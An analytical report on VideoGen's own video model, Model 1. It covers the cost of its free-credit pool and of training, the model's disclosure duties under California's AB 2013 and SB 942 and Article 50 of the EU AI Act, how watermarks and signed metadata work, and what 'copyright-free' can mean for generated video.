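| Wan3.0 | 1080p | 30 seconds | 20 | $120 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1080p | 30 seconds | 20 | About 3,000 yuan (about $430) |

None of these models can produce ten minutes in one pass, and the prices in the table do not include planning the clips and joining them. Model 1 is supposed to do that too, so VideoGen could reasonably charge more for ten minutes than a supplier charges for the same amount of footage.

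Model 1's price per minute might vary with the length of the video. If the model generates a whole video in a single pass, the computation required could grow faster than the video's length, and a flat price per second would make long videos less profitable than short ones. If it joins separate clips, a flat price would fit its costs better.

### How many videos $1 million buys

With Wan3.0's price standing in for Model 1's, the pool pays for:

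$1,000,000 / $120 ≈ 8,300 videos of ten minutes

This assumes that every video is good enough to keep. 爱范儿, in *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026), writes that the high price of leading models makes every attempt feel like burning money. A creator who keeps one attempt in three pays for three videos, on average, to get one:

3 × $120 = $360 per finished video

$1,000,000 / $360 ≈ 2,800 finished videos

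The result depends heavily on which model's price is used as a stand-in. The pool of free credits would buy about 23,000 videos at MAGI-2's price, but only about 2,300 at Seedance 2.5's. If one attempt in three is kept, those figures fall to about 7,800 and just under 800.

An average of three attempts also hides a lot of luck. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, a creator with enough credits for exactly three has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing usable:

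(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

Small grants would therefore leave many people without a finished film. Larger grants would reach fewer people but give each a better chance of finishing one.

Keeping one attempt in three may seem wasteful, but a fairly reliable model can produce that result over ten minutes. Suppose each 30-second stretch has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. All twenty are acceptable in about 36% of videos. A creator who has to regenerate the whole video after any fault would make 2.8 attempts on average, at a cost of about $335. If the creator can replace only the faulty stretches, the average cost is:

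$120 / 0.95 ≈ $126

The pool would then pay for about 7,900 finished videos instead of 3,000. VideoGen has not described any editing controls for Model 1, so it is unclear which estimate is closer to what creators will get.

Cheap drafts can also reduce the cost of failed attempts. Google lets users of Gemini Omni generate drafts at a lower resolution and enlarge only the version they approve. Suppose a draft and an enlargement each cost half the full price. Making three drafts and enlarging one would cost twice the full price, while three full attempts would cost three times the full price.

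VideoGen recommends its Low tier for drafts, which costs a twentieth as much as Max. But rerunning the same prompt at a higher tier makes a new clip, possibly with a different model, so a good draft does not guarantee a good final version.

### What the credits cost VideoGen

A company that gives away $1 million in credits does not necessarily spend $1 million. Its cost depends on how many credits people use and how much it pays to generate each video:

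cost to the company = V × u × r

The free credits cost the company *V* × *u* × *r*, where *V* is their value at list price, *u* is the share that people use, and *r* is the cost of generating a video divided by its list price. For example, if people use 80% of $1 million in credits and generation costs half the list price, the company spends $400,000. These percentages are illustrative, since VideoGen has not published its costs.

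Some credits usually go unused, especially if they expire. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, for example, credits normally expire a year after purchase or issue, and customers cannot sell them or give them away. Similar terms would lower VideoGen's cost.

The other factor, *r*, depends partly on which models the credits cover. VideoGen pays the supplier when a customer spends a free credit on Seedance or Veo, but pays only for computing when the customer spends it on Model 1. That computing costs little extra if VideoGen has already rented processors that would otherwise be idle. Limiting the credits to Model 1 would probably make the pool cheaper.

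Credits can also cost a company more than their face value when people use them. This happens if the company sells video for less than it costs to generate, which makes *r* greater than 1. A list price is a poor guide to the cost of generating video. The tenfold price gap between MAGI-2 and Seedance 2.5 may exist because Sand.ai has a more efficient model, accepts a lower profit margin or is willing to lose money while it attracts customers.

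### Paying for a model instead of for clips

As a router, VideoGen pays another company for each clip and keeps the difference between that price and what its customer pays. If demand falls, it pays that company less. With its own model, it no longer pays a supplier for each clip, but it has to pay for training before it sells anything and for computing afterwards.

Training pays for itself only after enough videos. If *F* is the cost of training, *p* the price a supplier would charge for ten minutes and *c* the company's own computing cost for the same length, the number of ten-minute videos needed to break even is:

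n = F / (p − c)

Suppose training costs $5 million and computing costs $40 per video. Compared with buying videos from Wan3.0 at $120 each, the company saves $80 per video and breaks even after 62,500 videos. Compared with MAGI-2 at $43, it saves only $3 per video and breaks even after about 1.7 million. A cheap new competitor can therefore make a model not worth its training cost, even if it looked like a sensible investment when training began.

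MAGI-2 gives some idea of the size of *F*. Sand.ai trained it on 4 trillion tokens, about three times as many as the preview version, as *MAGI-2* reports. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and MAGI-2 uses about 28 billion parameters at a time:

6 × 28 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 6.7 × 10²³ operations

A data-centre processor that completes 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 470,000 hours for this. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $1.2 million. The rule leaves out most of attention's computation. The estimate also excludes failed experiments, collecting and captioning videos, the separate model that enlarges the picture, and salaries. The full cost of developing MAGI-2 was probably several times higher.

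A developer can spend less by training a smaller network. The AI company Reka trained *Rho-1* (2026), a 19-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and video, from scratch. A developer can also adapt a model whose weights are public, which avoids most of the training. Sand.ai plans to release MAGI-2's weights, according to 爱范儿, so other companies may soon be able to run it on their own processors, if the licence permits. VideoGen has not disclosed whether it trained Model 1 from scratch.

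The computing cost of a video depends on how busy the processors are. Suppose renting eight processors costs $20 an hour in total, and they take two hours to make a ten-minute video. The video costs $40 if the processors are always busy, but $80 if they are idle half the time, which is already more than MAGI-2's list price. A router avoids this problem because its suppliers bear the cost of idle processors. VideoGen's limited release of Model 1 should at least help it avoid renting far more processors than it needs.

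Training is also rarely a one-time expense. Sand.ai followed its preview model with a much larger one after three months, and Google cut its price by 30% when it released a new version. A company with its own model has to keep improving it while the price of buying clips elsewhere falls. The expense affects even large companies, and gen-ai.news linked a 75% fall in Alibaba's quarterly profit to heavy investment in AI infrastructure.

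Owning a model may also affect which model VideoGen picks for its customers. Because it charges the same for every clip in a tier, it earns more when it uses a cheaper model. If it added Model 1 to the router, each request sent to Model 1 would cost it very little while processors were idle, but it would pay the supplier's full price to send the same request to Seedance. VideoGen does not mention cost among its reasons for choosing a model.

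## What VideoGen must disclose as the developer of a model

VideoGen still passes requests for ordinary clips to other companies' models, so it can usually refer questions about training data to those companies. For Model 1, regulators and customers would put those questions to VideoGen itself. The three most important laws are AB 2013 and SB 942 in California, where VideoGen is based, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act.

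### AB 2013: a public summary of training data

AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI system to describe its training data on its own website before it makes the system publicly available to Californians. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The summary must include:

- the sources or owners of the data sets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
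- the types of data and roughly how many items there are
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

A developer can meet these requirements without listing individual videos. It can give the number of items as a range, for example.

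The law has no minimum company size, so it can apply to a start-up. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for the public. Retraining or fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so VideoGen would not avoid the law by adapting a model with public weights. It would have to describe the data it used itself, but it is less clear how much it would have to find out about the original developer's data.

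VideoGen could argue that Model 1 is not yet publicly available, because teams need the company's approval to use it. But any team can apply, which weakens that argument. A general release in California would clearly make the model publicly available.

AB 2013 sets no penalty, but California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

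xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. President Trump had also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. AB 2013 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

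### SB 942: marks and a detection tool

SB 942 applies to whoever creates a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. Such a company has three main duties:

- It must put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file the system generates. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.
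- It must offer users a visible or audible label that identifies the content as AI-generated. The user decides whether to include it.
- It must provide a free public tool that checks whether its system made or altered a file.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A single violation that lasted 30 days would cost $150,000.

SB 942 was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026. An amending law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026, about two months before VideoGen released Model 1. Unless the legislature has changed the date again, SB 942 has applied since that August.

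It is unclear whether SB 942 covers VideoGen. The company advertises "over 5 million creators and teams" on its *AI B-Roll Generator* page, but this is a total with no time period, and many of those people may have used the service only once. The legal threshold also counts visitors, even those without an account.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Model 1 alone very probably has far fewer than a million monthly users, since only approved teams can use it. VideoGen's whole service might have more than a million, but the company has not published a monthly figure.

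Even if VideoGen is below the threshold, SB 942 can affect the clips it obtains from larger companies. A covered company that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, so a router could lose access to a model.

### Article 50: marked files and disclosed deepfakes

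Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read and detect. The mark must be as effective, reliable and robust as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. Anyone who uses the system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered media that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Suppose the bakery from the earlier example uses Model 1 and a photograph of its founder to make a realistic film of her at work. The bakery would have to tell viewers that the film is AI-generated, even if she had agreed to it. If the film were obviously artistic, satirical or fictional, the bakery could disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the viewing.

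These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Model 1 came out in October, so it would not qualify for the extra time.

Article 50 has no minimum number of users and can apply to companies outside the EU if they offer a system in the EU or people use its output there. VideoGen has a German-language site, and its *Privacy Policy* (2024) has a section for users in the EU and UK. The company has not announced whether any of the teams using Model 1 are European.

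The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000.

Releasing its own model changes VideoGen's obligations less under Article 50 than under AB 2013. The EU counts a company as a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. VideoGen may already have been a provider because of its storyboard tool, even when the tool relied on other companies' models. With its own model, VideoGen can no longer rely on a supplier to mark the video.

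Article 53 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's guidelines normally count a text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. MAGI-2's training took several times that amount, by the rough estimate in the previous section. VideoGen has not disclosed how many operations Model 1's training took.

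### How hidden watermarks and signed metadata work

A hidden watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that people do not notice but software can detect. In a simple version, the developer makes a secret list *w* of random +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and adds it faintly to the frame *x*:

x′ = x + αw

The number *α* sets the strength. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its entry in the secret list and averages the results:

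c = (x′₁w₁ + x′₂w₂ + … + x′ₙwₙ) / n

In an unmarked frame, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out, so *c* is close to 0. In a marked frame, *c* is close to *α*.

The method works because a frame has so many pixels. Suppose the mark changes each pixel by one level on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and pixels typically differ from the average by 50 levels. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 of them, so the typical chance error in *c* is:

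50 / √921,600 ≈ 0.05

A marked frame scores about 1, which is 19 times the chance error. If later compression removes nine-tenths of the mark's strength, a single frame scores only 0.1, which is too close to the chance error to be reliable. But if every frame has its own secret pattern, the detector can combine 100 frames, or about four seconds of video. That divides the chance error by ten and makes the mark reliable to detect again.

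Many newer watermarks use two neural networks instead of a fixed list, one to hide a message and the other to read it. Developers train the networks together on damaged copies so that the message survives common kinds of editing.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the video file that can name the AI system and the date. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The software also computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data it covers changes. It then signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

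The two methods respond differently to editing:

| Change to the video | Hidden watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out an excerpt | Survives if the excerpt contains enough of the pattern | No longer matches, unless the editing program signs a new record that refers to the old one |
| Re-encoding | Becomes weaker, and may disappear under heavy compression | No longer matches, or the software drops it |
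| Screen recording | Becomes weaker still as the size and frame timing change, but can survive | Missing, because the recording is a new file |

Someone who finds no mark cannot conclude that a video is real. Watermarks and signed records work better together because a watermark can hold an identifier that leads to a signed record stored online. The record then remains available after a screen recording removes it from the file. The EU's draft code of practice on marking, published in December 2025, calls for several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient.

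A ten-minute video gives a detector plenty of material, but people often share short excerpts. If the detector needs 30 seconds of video to read the full identifier, it may detect only that AI made a ten-second excerpt, not which video the excerpt came from. An excerpt from later in the video would also lack a visible label that appears only on the opening frame.

Editors can also put a short generated scene into a long real film. A detector that averages over the whole film might miss it, so it has to check small sections separately. Ten minutes contains 600 one-second sections. If the detector wrongly flags one real section in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

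1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

At one false alarm per million sections, the chance of a false alarm in a ten-minute video falls to 0.06%. A detector for long videos therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that checks a single short clip.

### What VideoGen publishes for Model 1

VideoGen does not appear to have published a summary of Model 1's training data, and it does not mention the data in the summary of its launch announcement.

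The privacy policy is from June 2024, more than two years before the release. VideoGen lists names, contact details and payment data among the information customers provide, but not uploaded pictures or voices. Its stated purposes include studying how people use the service in order to improve it, but not training a video model. The list of purposes is not exhaustive, so the policy does not show whether VideoGen used customers' material to train Model 1.

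Model 1's invisible watermark is the kind of mark that Article 50 requires, but VideoGen has not published how well the watermark survives editing. The company also has not said whether the watermark contains the version, time and identifier listed in SB 942, whether the company adds signed metadata to videos, or whether the public can check a video for the watermark.

VideoGen does not appear to have published what its content screening blocks, or whether users need a person's consent to generate that person's likeness from a reference image. For edited videos, VideoGen's *Media sources explained* recommends Wikimedia partly for its pictures of celebrities and athletes. A free licence for such a picture normally covers the photographer's copyright but not the rights of the person pictured. California, for example, lets people sue a company that knowingly uses their likeness in advertising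 without consent.

### "Copyright-free" videos

Before it had its own model, VideoGen promised "copyright-free videos" in its launch post, *Generate professional videos in seconds*. The promise was about stock footage, which customers could use without negotiating for each clip.

The phrase was imprecise even then, because someone usually still owns the copyright in a stock clip and the customer gets a licence to use it. VideoGen describes this more accurately on the German page for its stock-footage editor, where it promises a commercial licence with no need to credit the source. Its current sources include the free library Pexels, Wikimedia and, for Business customers, iStock by Getty Images.

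For generated video, the phrase could mean that the video does not infringe anyone's copyright. A stock licence cannot guarantee this, because a model may still produce something very close to a protected character or film. The risk depends on both the training data and what the user requests. VideoGen does not appear to have publicly promised to cover customers' legal costs if someone makes a claim over a Model 1 video.

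"Copyright-free" could also mean that nobody owns the copyright in the video. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A competitor might then be free to copy parts of an advert that Model 1 generated from one prompt. The customer could still have rights in a script they wrote, a picture they supplied or their own editing. VideoGen's storyboard tool leaves more of the creative choices to the customer than Model 1, which plans the story and shots itself.

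VideoGen's paid plans grant commercial use rights, but these rights do not create a copyright that would let customers stop others from copying their videos. VideoGen does not appear to have published separate terms on who owns Model 1's output.

The old phrase remains on VideoGen's site in a testimonial from Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive. The testimonial appears on the stock-footage page, under a banner for Model 1, and on the Seedance 2.5 page, which sells generated clips. Tan mentions neither model, so customers should not read his quotation as describing their rights in generated video.
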